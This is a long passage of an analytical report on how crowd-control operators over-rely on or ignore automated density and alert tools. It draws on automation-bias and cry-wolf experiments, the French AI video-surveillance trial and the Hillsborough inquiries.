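Operators can rely too much on a tool without believing that it is infallible. Students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, but they still overlooked many of the events it missed. The study's table of correlations shows that students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors, although the accompanying text states the reverse.

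If the software is good, it is sensible for an operator with a hundred cameras to watch to look first where it has detected something. But the operator may then never check the other cameras, and so never learn where the software performs badly.

People may also feel that the machine shares their responsibility. Students in Skitka's study tended to make more errors if they agreed that the aid let them hand off responsibility. This agreement had a correlation of 0.44 with overlooking events and 0.66 with following wrong instructions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The students answered the questions about responsibility after the trials, so some may have been explaining their errors in hindsight.

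Adding a second person did not significantly reduce either kind of error in another of Skitka's experiments, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a control room colleague might have a radio to answer. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes of light made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Several people in a control room may therefore each assume that someone else, or the software, is watching a particular area.

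### Experiments with surveillance video

Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013), in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, tested over-reliance in a task much closer to crowd monitoring. They simulated an aid for detecting and tracking people on video, and studied the effects of its accuracy, the confidence it displayed and the difficulty of the task. They measured how much participants relied on the aid, how demanding they found the work and how well they did on a second task, which indicates spare mental capacity.

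When the system displayed reliable information about its own confidence, workload fell significantly and spare capacity rose. An operator could use that capacity to look at more cameras, but might equally use it for radio calls. The benefit also depends on the confidence information being reliable. If a tool displays 90% confidence for alerts that are right only half the time, the display could discourage operators from checking alerts that need checking.

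In *Hybrid Security Systems*, Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024) asked thirty students and residents at Iowa State University to watch video of a walking crowd for 20 minutes and point out behaviour that could disturb the crowd. Only one of the two groups had been trained. Two weeks later, both groups repeated the task with software that detected abnormal behaviour.

With the software, untrained participants overlooked about 15 fewer incidents on average but made about 9 more mistakes. Their confidence in their own decisions still rose by 22 points on a 100-point scale. Trained participants overlooked about 18 fewer incidents, and their mistakes did not increase significantly. This suggests training helps people reject wrong detections. However, everyone used the software in the last session, apparently on the same video, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Abnormal behaviour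 in such research includes running or walking against the flow, which is easier to point out than a slowly developing crush.

There appears to be no controlled experiment on over-reliance among event crowd managers. Ameen and colleagues used the material closest to event crowd management, but their participants were not professionals and were not responsible for a real crowd.

### When a person and a tool do better together

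Researchers often compare people who have an automated aid with people who have none. A stricter test compares the person and software together with whichever of the two does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone made both comparisons across 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). The same researchers repeated the comparisons for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the results, and checked samples of 30 papers themselves at each stage.

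Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive figure means the combination did better.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results included | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Combination compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (from 171 results) |

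The software usually helped, but people often lost part of the benefit by following it when it was wrong or overruling it when it was right. In the 2024 analysis, a person using the software did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two at the task (+0.46), but worse than the software alone when the software was better (−0.54).

In an experiment cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time on their own, the software 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the software again 73% and the two together only 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

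A control room has tasks of both kinds. Software may count a large crowd better than a person can, while an experienced manager is likely to be better at judging whether that crowd is in danger. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task. This suggests that an operator could make the software's count less accurate by correcting it by eye, and would lose the benefit of stronger human judgement by letting the software decide whether the crowd is in danger.

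The experiments varied so much that their averages cannot predict the result in a particular control room. The 2026 analysis excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the 2024 figures are probably the better guide to conventional crowd-density tools.

### How a crowd tool could mislead its operator

The experiments and the known weaknesses of crowd sensors suggest three ways over-reliance could endanger a crowd. All three are inferences, since no field study has measured how often operators make these mistakes at events.

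#### A quiet dashboard taken for a safe site

Suppose an operator who scans the cameras and listens to stewards would notice 60% of dangerous crowds without any tool. Suppose also that the tool's chance of detecting a crowd is unrelated to the operator's. The share of dangerous crowds that at least one of them notices then depends on whether the operator keeps checking:

| Dangerous crowds the tool detects | Noticed if the operator keeps checking | Noticed if the operator waits for alerts |
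|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 0% (camera not working) | 60% | 0% |

An operator who waits for alerts from a tool that detects half of the dangerous crowds does worse than an operator with no tool. Users of the French software could not tell which row of the table applied to them, because hardly anyone looked for the dense crowds it had missed. Checking would also help less than the table shows if the operator used the same cameras as the software, since a pillar or a flag hides people from both.

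A density tool also misses distress and tension. HSE points out that staff in the crowd can observe these at first hand. If these staff assume that the control room already knows about a problem, they may not report it, and the control room loses its best check on the software.

Tools that describe a scene in words may have a similar weakness. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), language and vision models given one task can omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. A model asked to count heads might therefore not mention smoke or a fallen barrier, even though both are visible. The paper predicts that people who trust such a model will not question the omission, but it bases this prediction on earlier research into automation bias, much of it in medicine and aviation.

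#### A failed or badly aimed camera taken for an empty area

When a camera stops working, the density map may show a fault, the last reading or zero people. The operator can tell that the reading is missing only if the map shows a fault. A frozen picture is harder to notice because the software can go on counting the same heads. If someone has knocked the camera out of position, the count may be right for the pavement in view but not include the crowd beside it.

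The crew of the Royal Majesty relied on a faulty instrument, but that case comes from shipping. A camera fault should be easier to discover, because anyone who opens the camera's picture may see that it is wrong. But an operator who sees a green zone on the map has no obvious reason to open the picture.

Even the camera picture can mislead an operator. Still's *Static crowd density (general)* shows that a crowd can appear denser from a low camera angle. The same angle hides people from counting software, so the crowd may look denser than it is while the count is too low. The operator cannot tell from that camera alone which to believe, but a steward on the spot or a view from higher up would help.

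#### A precise forecast taken for a certain one

In the earlier example of a gate that staff need to close, undercounting the people entering by a tenth lengthens the forecast from 10 minutes to 14 minutes 17 seconds. The forecast looks exact because it is given to the second, and an operator who trusts it will think there are more than seven minutes to spare when there are only 3 minutes 20 seconds. An operator who uses all of that apparent spare time will start the response more than four minutes too late.

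An operator who distrusts the forecast may still be influenced by it. *Stuck on Suggestions* examines the anchoring effect, which is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have already seen. If an experienced manager would have made a good estimate of eight minutes but settles on eleven after seeing the forecast, the tool has made the estimate worse.

The evidence is mixed on whether displaying a range or a confidence level helps. Dadashi and colleagues found that reliable confidence information reduced workload, but Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2024 analysis that displaying confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The two results are compatible because workload and performance are different outcomes.

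*Computational decision support for crowd management applications* notes that organisers have rarely used crowd models live. There is therefore little experience from events to show whether organisers rely too much on forecasts. Until now, doubts about the models may have protected them from doing so.

### How far the findings apply to crowd managers

Over-reliance could be worse at public events than in the laboratory. The students in Skitka's study had to respond to a task event about every 40 seconds, and could check the aid by looking at another part of the screen. A crowd manager may go a whole season without seeing a dangerous crowd, and may need to make a radio call to check a reading. If people check less when they don't expect a problem and when checking takes more effort, crowd managers are more likely than the students to make omission errors.

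However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and none in four others. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence or none. The number of studies is small, and Parasuraman and Manzey did find automation bias among experts, but these findings are a reason not to apply the students' 65% to experienced crowd managers.

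Rates of following wrong advice also vary widely between experiments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found a rate below 10% in both groups. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants always received advice before they had a chance to correct anything. Its low rates are therefore not evidence that operators will notice a problem when a dashboard shows no alert.

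Staff in cyber-security operation centres, like those in event control rooms, face large numbers of alerts. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, warn that analysts who use more automation to cope with these alerts may stop checking its output against other evidence. Analysts can often examine stored records of an attack later, but a crowd manager who postpones a check may find that the crowd has already changed.

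The French trial offers the closest field evidence. RATP staff relayed very few of the alerts they looked at, which suggests that operators do not accept every alert. Nobody recorded how often staff checked cameras that had raised no alert, so the trial cannot show whether they trusted the software too much when it raised none.

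## Why operators ignore alerts and tools

RATP staff passed on about one alert in 149 during the Olympics, which can have several explanations. An operator who has lost trust in the tool may close an alert without looking, and one who is busy with a radio call may never get to it. An operator may also open the camera, see a dense queue moving steadily, and correctly close the alert. The log may look the same in all three cases, even though the danger to the crowd is very different.

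### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many have proved false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces it to the very low thresholds that designers of safety systems usually set so as not to miss a critical event. Most alerts are then false, so operators trust the system less and respond later or not at all.

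The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect by measuring fear. In a 1971 experiment by Hess and Breznitz, 96 people waited six minutes for an electric shock they could not avoid, while the researchers used heart rate as a measure of fear. That experiment involved no false alarms, but Breznitz later used similar threats to study them, and found that people were less afraid at a second warning after the first had come to nothing. An operator at a screen is not afraid of being hurt, so these experiments cannot show how many alerts a control room will ignore.

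In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding computer task while being interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to a share of the alarms close to the share that were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on the same experiment, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on the response rate.

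Probability matching works badly if the operator cannot tell true alerts from false ones, even though it may feel like a fair compromise. Suppose 25 of 100 alerts are real and the operator responds to 25 at random. On average, about 6 of those will be real and 19 false, so about 19 real events get no response.

### When people can check

In a control room, an operator can usually check an alert by opening the camera feed. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how being able to check alarms affects people's responses to them. In four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies while an alarm system flagged containers that might be faulty. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of the alarms were correct.

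Participants in the first experiment had no way to check whether an alarm was correct. Of the 35 people whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all. Far fewer people matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability than in the study by Bliss and colleagues.

In the second experiment, people could check an alarm in about eight seconds but had to stop their other work to do it. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, most people checked nearly every one, and nobody ignored more than 90%. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds in the third experiment made little difference.

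When the fourth experiment added another task, people in the group with 90% false alarms did ignore most alarms, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. When 70% were false, checking was still the most common response. This suggests that an operator with time to look will tolerate many false alerts, but may start to dismiss them when the radio gets busy, which at an event is often when the crowd is densest.

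Checking alarms took time from other work. In the groups whose alarms were correct half the time or less, people completed an average of about 61 orders per session when they could check alarms and 75 when they could not.

Manzey and colleagues point out that ignoring alarms can be rational for someone who has no way to check them, although not from the point of view of safety. The reason is the relative cost of the two possible mistakes. Responding is worthwhile if:

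p > c / (c + m)

Whether to respond to an alert depends on the chance that it is real, the harm done by responding to a false alert and the harm done by ignoring a real one. In the experiments, both mistakes carried the same penalty, so it was worth responding only if more than half of the alerts were real. If ignoring a dangerous crowd is 1,000 times as bad as responding needlessly, it is worth responding even when only one alert in 1,000 is real. Responding only when most alerts are real was sensible in the laboratory, but it is therefore a serious mistake at a stadium gate.

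### How reliable an aid has to be

In a 2007 review, the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that people tended to do worse with an aid than without it when the aid was less than about 70% reliable. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies, and put the threshold at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. The often-quoted 70% is therefore a rough guide at best.

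The 70% threshold is also easy to misapply to crowd tools. Reliability in these analyses means the share of all outputs that are correct, including the times when the aid correctly raises no alert. In the earlier example of 60,000 camera checks, the software was right 99% of the time, yet only about one alert in 100 was correct. That software would easily pass a 70% test, but its false alerts would still exhaust the operator.

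Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The software's performance was above the confidence interval if they counted the pairs of aircraft it had correctly left alone, and below it if they did not. The share of alerts that are correct would be a more useful figure for a control room, but they found no statistically reliable link between that share and an aid's benefit.

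*Dual-Task Performance Consequences* notes that people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it. People also underuse accurate aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made poor use of an aid that was right about 93% of the time, and combined its advice with their own judgement much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. In a driving experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds. Operators may therefore still disregard a tool after a control room gets rid of its false alerts.

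### False alerts compared with missed events

Every threshold trades false alerts against missed events, so it matters which does more harm to the operator's work. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) compared the two. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid, one had an aid that was always right, and two had aids that were right in only 48 trials. One of these aids raised 32 false alerts, and the other failed to alert 32 times when the gauge was out of range.

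| | No aid | Always right | 32 false alerts | 32 missed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time after a correct alert | Not applicable | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Correct alerts that students accepted | Not applicable | 96% | 93% | 100% |

Students whose aid raised false alerts took about four times as long to respond to correct alerts as students whose aid was always right, probably because they read the gauge first. They still accepted 93% of the correct alerts, so the main effect was delay. They also accepted 35% of the false alerts, so the extra caution did not protect them well.

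False alerts also made these students worse at following the moving target, even when there was no alert. They followed it less accurately than students with no aid at all. Dixon and colleagues conclude that the students had stopped trusting the aid both when it gave an alert and when it didn't, and so kept looking at the gauge. In a control room, that could be useful if it led operators to look at cameras that had raised no alert, but they would have less time for everything else.

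Manzey and colleagues found no such effect. People in their experiments judged alarms and silence separately, each by how often it was right. The disagreement leaves open whether a crowd tool with many false alerts makes its operator more watchful or only slower. The experiment by Dixon and colleagues cannot settle this for control rooms, because it had just eight students in each group and a failure in every second trial.

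One proposed explanation fits crowd monitoring well. People notice a false alert at once but may never find out about a missed event. In the French trial, users rarely looked for events the software missed, so their opinion of it must have depended mostly on the unnecessary alerts they saw.

### Staff reactions in the French trial

The Comité d'évaluation asked staff about the software during its visits. Staff in Paris and Cannes who had been discouraged by the early flood of alerts became more positive as they learned to use the software and worked better with its suppliers. One Paris officer, interviewed during the Olympics, said of the software, "It may be the future, not the present."

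Many of the complaints in Paris were about the software's interfaces and record-keeping rather than false alerts. Operators had to work with three different interfaces. New alerts made no sound, so someone had to keep watching the screen for them. The law required a log of every alert and what staff did about it, but the software could not produce one, so the operator filled in a spreadsheet by hand. Together, these tasks took up one person's full working time.

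The Paris police also told the committee that officers had not fully adopted or used the software during the Olympics. Operator training had clashed with the final preparations, and for an event of that size commanders relied on routines they knew would work. That decision was defensible, because an unfamiliar tool can itself cause mistakes and the police had exceptional numbers of officers on the streets to notice trouble without it.

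During the trial, the law allowed the software only at events, so officers could not practise with it in an ordinary week. Apart from the Games, these events rarely lasted more than two or three days, according to *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi*, a report for the French Senate (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025). At the Roland-Garros site, the operator needed several attempts during the event to find thresholds that made sense for police work. Staff therefore had to learn the tool during events, when they had least time to do so.

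In Cannes, time was short partly because the law allowed only municipal police officers to handle the alerts. The town preferred to have its officers on the streets during a big event, and the rules excluded its civilian video operators, who knew the cameras well. The 11,555 alerts left unhandled during the film festival were therefore probably due to too little time, not lost trust.

Besides raising the thresholds for later events, Cannes gave operators several screens, a separate window for alerts and an electronic log. Staff were satisfied with the new setup and could now do other work while using the software. Many alerts were still wrong, but staff said the results made more sense than before, especially for weapons. The software now detected the guns of soldiers on patrol, which it had missed at the festival. Because the town made these changes together, nobody can tell how much of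 the improvement came from fewer alerts and how much from a better workstation.

Railway staff were more favourable from the start. In an internal SNCF survey, five of six video operators wanted the trials to continue. One operator told the committee that the number of false alerts was not a nuisance because their cause was always clear. Opinions were more mixed about the detection of abandoned objects, for which most alerts during the Olympics were false. It could also be hard to find the cause of an alert because the software did not mark it on the picture.

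The survey is weak evidence because only six people answered it, and their employer was asking. Still, the SNCF operator's remark suggests that it matters whether operators can see why an alert was false, a factor the experiments mostly left out. An operator who can see that a puddle or a reflection set off the alert knows when to expect the same mistake again, and has less reason to distrust alerts about other things.

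Dumont and de La Gontrie report that all four users wanted to make the system permanent or at least extend the trial. Some of the Dutch crowd managers, by contrast, had rejected tools they found inaccurate. But the users' support for the whole system is weak evidence about density alerts in particular. SNCF itself thought these alerts brought only a minor security benefit, and saw more promise in using them to manage passenger flow.

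### When dismissing an alert is correct

*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) distinguishes false alarms, which signal an emergency that has not happened, from nuisance alarms, which are annoying because the system does not account for context. Many of the alerts French operators dismissed were nuisance alarms. Of SNCF's 102 correct alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics, 81 were for cleaning equipment, which was unattended but required no action from the operator.

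RATP found one in 305 of its correct density alerts useful. Most gave operators no reason to act, because many security and event staff were already in the stations. If stewards are managing a dense queue and it is moving, sending another team would only take that team away from somewhere else.

RATP's figure is therefore probably low mainly because operators dismissed alerts with good reason. RATP classified its alerts as correct or false, so somebody must have examined them, but the counts do not show whether the operator examined them at the time.

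The Paris police acted on about one in eight of the alerts they counted at the Paralympics, so density alerts may sometimes warrant action at other events too.

A control room would have to record whether operators opened the picture and how long they took to find out why they dismiss alerts. If operators leave alerts unopened mainly in the busiest hours, they probably lack time. If they also do so in quiet hours, they have probably stopped trusting the tool. If they open the picture and then close the alert, someone can check the footage to see whether they were right. The published French figures do not include these details, so they cannot show how common lost trust was.

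### How a sound judgement becomes a dangerous habit

An operator is right to check each density alert, even when nothing turns out to be wrong, but may gradually stop doing so. After a hundred harmless alerts from the same station entrance, the operator may only glance at the picture, and later may close the alert without opening the picture at all. A simple log would not show this change, and for a long time the outcome would be just as good.

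Operators can read too much into a long run of harmless alerts. If 1 in 100 density alerts signalled real danger, there would still be a 5% chance that 300 in a row were harmless. The run is even weaker evidence if a few crowds set off many of the alerts, as may have happened at RATP.

Suppose instead that only one alert in 1,000 points to a dangerous crowd and each check takes a minute. Finding that crowd then takes about 17 hours of checking. Preventing a crush easily justifies that time, but 999 of those minutes feel wasted to the operator, and they may be spread over several seasons.

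Manzey and colleagues found that people kept checking when 90% of alarms were false, but their participants had far more reason to continue than RATP's operators. The experiment gave even the group with the fewest faults a correct alarm every three or four minutes. RATP found only one of its 346 density alerts useful, about 1/35 of the lowest share of correct alarms in the experiment. Nobody has shown that operators keep looking carefully when so few alerts are useful.

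A dangerous alert may also look the same as the harmless ones. Suppose a concourse passes 4 people per square metre after every match and clears within ten minutes. One evening, someone has locked the exit. The tool raises the same alert, from the same camera, at the usual time. Only the camera picture or a steward's report can show that people are no longer getting out, and an operator who closes the alert out of habit will check neither.

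The habit can do harm even when the operator does respond to the alert, because the response may come too late. In the earlier example, staff who needed to close a gate had 3 minutes 20 seconds to spare. An operator who finishes a radio call and some paperwork before opening the picture, as on every other evening, could easily take four minutes.

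## Stadium incidents: seeing the danger and recognising it

A control room can miss a dangerous crowd because it lacks data, such as the number of people in an enclosure. Staff can also have the data but misread it because they expect a different problem, so that they mistake people escaping a crush for people starting a riot. Software can supply missing data, but it may do little for a commander who expects the wrong kind of trouble. Official inquiries into three stadium incidents help distinguish these two failures. The inquiries cannot establish what a commander would have done with a density display or forecast that was not available, so any claim about what these tools would have changed is a judgement.

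### Hillsborough, 1989

On 15 April 1989, Liverpool played Nottingham Forest in an FA Cup semi-final at Hillsborough, a football ground in Sheffield, England. A crowd crush behind the Liverpool goal killed 97 people, two of whom died years later.

The judge Peter Taylor began hearing evidence a month after the match. Taylor (1989), in *The Hillsborough Stadium Disaster*, drew on 174 witnesses and concluded that the immediate cause was the failure to close off two enclosures that were already too full. An independent panel reviewed the evidence again in 2012, and in 2016 an inquest jury found that all the victims were unlawfully killed. A criminal jury acquitted the police commander of manslaughter in 2019. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, published its findings in December 2025.

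Taylor thought that a drunken minority had made the crush outside the ground worse. According to the IOPC's *Hillsborough investigation*, however, the IOPC, the panel and the inquests later found no evidence that supporters' behaviour had contributed to the disaster.

Liverpool supporters with standing tickets were allocated a terrace divided into pens by fences. Once through the turnstiles, they saw a tunnel straight ahead, which led to pens 3 and 4 behind the goal. The side pens had more room, but their entrances were out of sight and poorly signposted. A high fence with gates less than a metre wide separated the pens from the pitch.

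Police ran the match from a small raised control box at the corner of the terrace. Its windows overlooked the pens, and its five screens showed pictures from cameras that could zoom in on the terrace, the turnstiles and the road outside. The commander, David Duckenfield, had taken over the police division 19 days earlier and had not policed the ground for about ten years. Superintendent Murray, who advised him, had done the same job at the previous year's semi-final.

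The table combines Taylor's timings with the IOPC's. All times are in the afternoon.

| Time | What the control box could see or hear | What the officers there took it to mean | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | Pens 3 and 4 filling, side pens nearly empty | Supporters would "find their own level" | Asked people in pens 3 and 4 to move forward |
| 2.30 | A growing crowd at the turnstiles | Everyone would be inside by 3.00 | Kept to the planned kick-off |
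| 2.47 to 2.52 | Radio requests to open the exit gates before someone died | An emergency outside the ground | Ordered the gates open, but gave no order about the tunnel |
| 2.52 to 2.57 | About 2,000 people coming in through Gate C | Duckenfield later said he expected them to pause on the concourse | Left the tunnel open |
| 2.55 to 3.03 | People climbing out of the pens and standing beside the pitch | Crowd trouble, perhaps a pitch invasion | Asked for dog handlers |
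| 3.04 to 3.06 | An officer at the fence signalling to stop the match | Still disorder | Called in all available police |
| About 3.07 | Murray, now at the fence, asking by radio for ambulances | A crush with casualties | Passed on the request |

#### The missing count

The club counted people electronically at the turnstiles, but not in each pen. Its system displayed a warning when a section came within 15% of its capacity. For the whole terrace, which had a capacity of 10,100, that meant about 8,600 people. The turnstiles recorded only 7,038 and did not count those who came in through Gate C. On these figures, the warning never appeared while people were dying in two of the pens.

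The police also had no reliable figure for how many people a pen could hold. The club and the police used capacities of 1,200 for pen 3 and 1,000 for pen 4. A government scientist calculated after the disaster that the safe figures were 822 and 871. A display using the old figure would therefore have shown pen 3 as exactly full when it held 46% more people than was safe.

Officers also could not judge density by eye. The Green Guide allowed at most 5.4 people per square metre on a terrace in good condition. Duckenfield thought a pen was full when people stood "shoulder to shoulder and chest to back", which is much denser. Taylor and his advisers stood in a measured room at 5.4, 8 and 10 people per square metre, and found that the permitted maximum gave people far more space than they would have had in a pen the police considered full.

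A density display with correct limits would have shown a figure that nobody had. The IOPC found that pens 3 and 4 were full or very close to it by about 2.40, and Taylor put them above the Green Guide's maximum by 2.50. An alert at that maximum might have come between two and twelve minutes before the main inrush through Gate C. A few officers could have closed the tunnel, as they had in 1988, so twelve minutes would probably have been enough time and two minutes barely enough.

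It is much less certain that the police would have used that time. At ordinary league matches they filled the pens one after another, but at semi-finals they opened all of them and left supporters to spread out. The central pens had been uncomfortably overcrowded at the semi-finals of 1987 and 1988. The same alert would probably have gone off at both matches, which ended without disaster. That experience could have given Murray good reason to discount a third alert.

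The uneven filling was visible without software. According to the IOPC's *The situation in the pens*, it was clear from 2.15. At 2.45, the BBC commentator John Motson, on the roof of the south stand, noticed that the side pens were little more than half full and stopped in the middle of a rehearsal. He thought 2,000 ticket holders had stayed away, but they were outside in a crush he did not know about.

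The IOPC found that no officer at that end had a written duty to watch how full the pens were. Duckenfield believed it was the stewards' job, while the club had told its stewards to leave crowd control to the police. Even with a density display, it would still have been unclear who had to respond to it.

#### A forecast from the turnstile figures

The police could have foreseen the crush outside from figures the club already had. At about 2.00 pm, the turnstile count was 12,000, compared with 20,000 at the same time a year earlier. Far more of the 12,000 were Nottingham supporters than Liverpool supporters. If the count covered the whole ground, at most 6,000 were Liverpool supporters, so more than 18,000 of Liverpool's 24,256 ticket holders still had to enter through 23 turnstiles.

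The outcome depends on how fast the turnstiles worked:

| Rate per turnstile | Admitted in the hour before kick-off | Still outside at 3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour (the club's expectation) | 23,000 | None |
| 750 an hour (the Green Guide's maximum) | 17,250 | About 1,000 |
| 600 an hour (the rate at the worst period) | 13,800 | About 4,450 |

These figures are generous, because they hold only if people arrived evenly and every turnstile was equally busy. But the seven turnstiles for the terrace had to admit 10,100 people, and more than 5,000 were waiting outside by 2.45. Murray's advice that everyone would be in by 3.00 was therefore realistic only at the club's optimistic rate.

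According to the IOPC's *Complaints and conduct matters related to the events of the day*, neither Murray nor Duckenfield checked the turnstile counts. The two men had agreed to delay the match only for an outside cause such as fog or a blocked motorway, not for late arrivals in large numbers. When a constable in the crowd asked for a delay, those in the control box refused. So although a forecast on a screen in front of the two men could have prompted them to delay the kick-off before the crowd became unmanageable, there is strong reason to doubt that it would have.

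#### The gate and the tunnel

At 2.47, Superintendent Marshall, who was in charge outside, radioed a request to open the exit gates. He repeated it twice, finally warning that someone would be killed. A steward opened Gate C at 2.52, and an estimated 2,240 people came through in about five minutes. Many went down the steep tunnel towards the pens.

Taylor accepted that Duckenfield was right by then to order the gates open, but called the failure to close the tunnel "a blunder of the first magnitude". People assumed for years that his order had opened Gate C, but the IOPC's *The second opening of Gate C* leaves this unproven, since nobody involved in opening the gate has said that they heard the order. An alert that made Duckenfield hesitate might therefore not have kept the gate shut, whereas an order to close the tunnel would have protected the pens whoever had opened the gate.

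The officers who needed to act lacked the necessary information. Those on the concourse could have blocked the tunnel, but they could not see that the pens were full and did not know that the gate was about to open. Officers inside the ground did not know about the crush outside, and those outside did not know that the side pens still had space. Only the officers in the control box could see both crowds, and they did not tell either group of officers about the other crowd.

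Officers' handling of Gate A, which served a seated stand, shows that a controlled opening was possible. They formed a cordon first, directed people to the stand and closed the gate once the pressure had eased. The IOPC could not establish who organised this. Taylor found that Duckenfield had sent officers to Gate A because he feared that people without seats would run onto the pitch from the unfenced stand. People entering through Gate C could not reach the pitch, so nobody thought they needed to watch where those people went.

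A density map would have shown that pens 3 and 4 were full, but it would have taken a forecast to show where the people at Gate C would go. Suppose half of the 2,240 went down the tunnel. That would have added 1,120 people to the two pens, about two-thirds of their combined safe capacity of 1,693. A tool that simulated the gate opening beforehand could have given the most important advice, which was to block the tunnel before opening the gate.

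Whether Duckenfield would have followed that advice is a matter of judgement. At the inquests, jurors heard that he had at least three minutes to consider the consequences of opening the gate. Reuters' *Hillsborough police chief admits his mistake caused 96 deaths* reports that he admitted he "froze". According to Channel 4 News, he also agreed that closing the tunnel would have prevented the tragedy. A clear recommendation might have helped a commander in that state, or he might not have taken it in. Murray already knew that people would probably head for the tunnel, but that knowledge did not lead him to consider the danger.

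A simple sensor that sent an alert each time Gate C opened would have added little. Stewards opened the gate 24 times between 2.29 and 2.48, to let officers through or to eject someone, and no supporter came in any of those times. The sensor would have sent more than one alert a minute on average, without giving anyone a reason to act.

#### A crush taken for disorder

From about 2.55, people in the pens were fighting for breath. The IOPC's *The view from the PCB* says that the position of the police control box (PCB) should have given officers a good view of the situation. They saw people climbing into the stand above, but some people had done the same in 1988. When others climbed the front fence, the officers assumed it was crowd trouble, and at 3.03 they asked for dog handlers. Duckenfield later said he had not connected this with the opening of Gate C.

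The Hillsborough Independent Panel's *Hillsborough Report 2012* confirms that cameras were sending pictures of people in distress to the control box, so missing data cannot explain this part of the delay. The officers had prepared for hooliganism. Their written orders forbade anyone to leave the terrace for the track without a senior officer's consent, except for medical treatment, and the police had put that rule in capital letters after a minor pitch invasion in 1988. No tool had advised the officers that the terrace was safe, so automation bias cannot explain this part of the delay either.

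Some officers on the track were also slow to recognise the danger. When pressure burst open the gate in front of pen 3 at 2.57, the constable who regularly worked there shut it again. About a minute later, a group of officers who did not normally work at Hillsborough arrived in front of the pens. The IOPC's *The emergency response* describes how some of them saw at once that something was wrong and opened the next gate. Their unfamiliarity with the ground was not their only advantage over officers in the control box, since they were much closer and could hear the screams, but the constable who shut the first gate was just as close.

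Distance hid the danger from some people. Superintendent Greenwood, the commander inside the ground, walked towards the pens from the halfway line and did not think they were overcrowded until he was very near. Motson, on the roof of the south stand, recognised overcrowding well before the match stopped. A view from above could therefore be enough to recognise overcrowding for someone who was not expecting a pitch invasion.

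At this stage, a density display showing pens 3 and 4 far above their limit beside half-empty pens might have led the officers to ask whether people were climbing to escape. This is conjecture, since they had no such display, and they could equally have read the high density as a mob pressing towards the pitch. The display could not have shown who was unable to breathe. The information would also have come late, since Taylor put the time before irreversible brain damage at four minutes, and those in the control box took about twelve to recognise the crush.

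The evidence of what officers knew is less reliable than the video and radio recordings. South Yorkshire Police reviewed its officers' written accounts before submitting them to Taylor's inquiry, and the IOPC found that the force had amended 327 of them, almost one in four. One of the force's aims was to deny that the police were responsible for safety in the pens. Some officers may therefore have noticed more, or known more about closing the tunnel, than their accounts suggest.

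### Paris, 2022

Nobody died at the Champions League final between Liverpool and Real Madrid on 28 May 2022, but many people were in danger outside the Stade de France, near Paris. The European football association UEFA, which owned the event, commissioned an independent review and published it the following February (UEFA, 2023). The review panel called the evening a near miss, meaning an event that almost becomes a disaster with many deaths.

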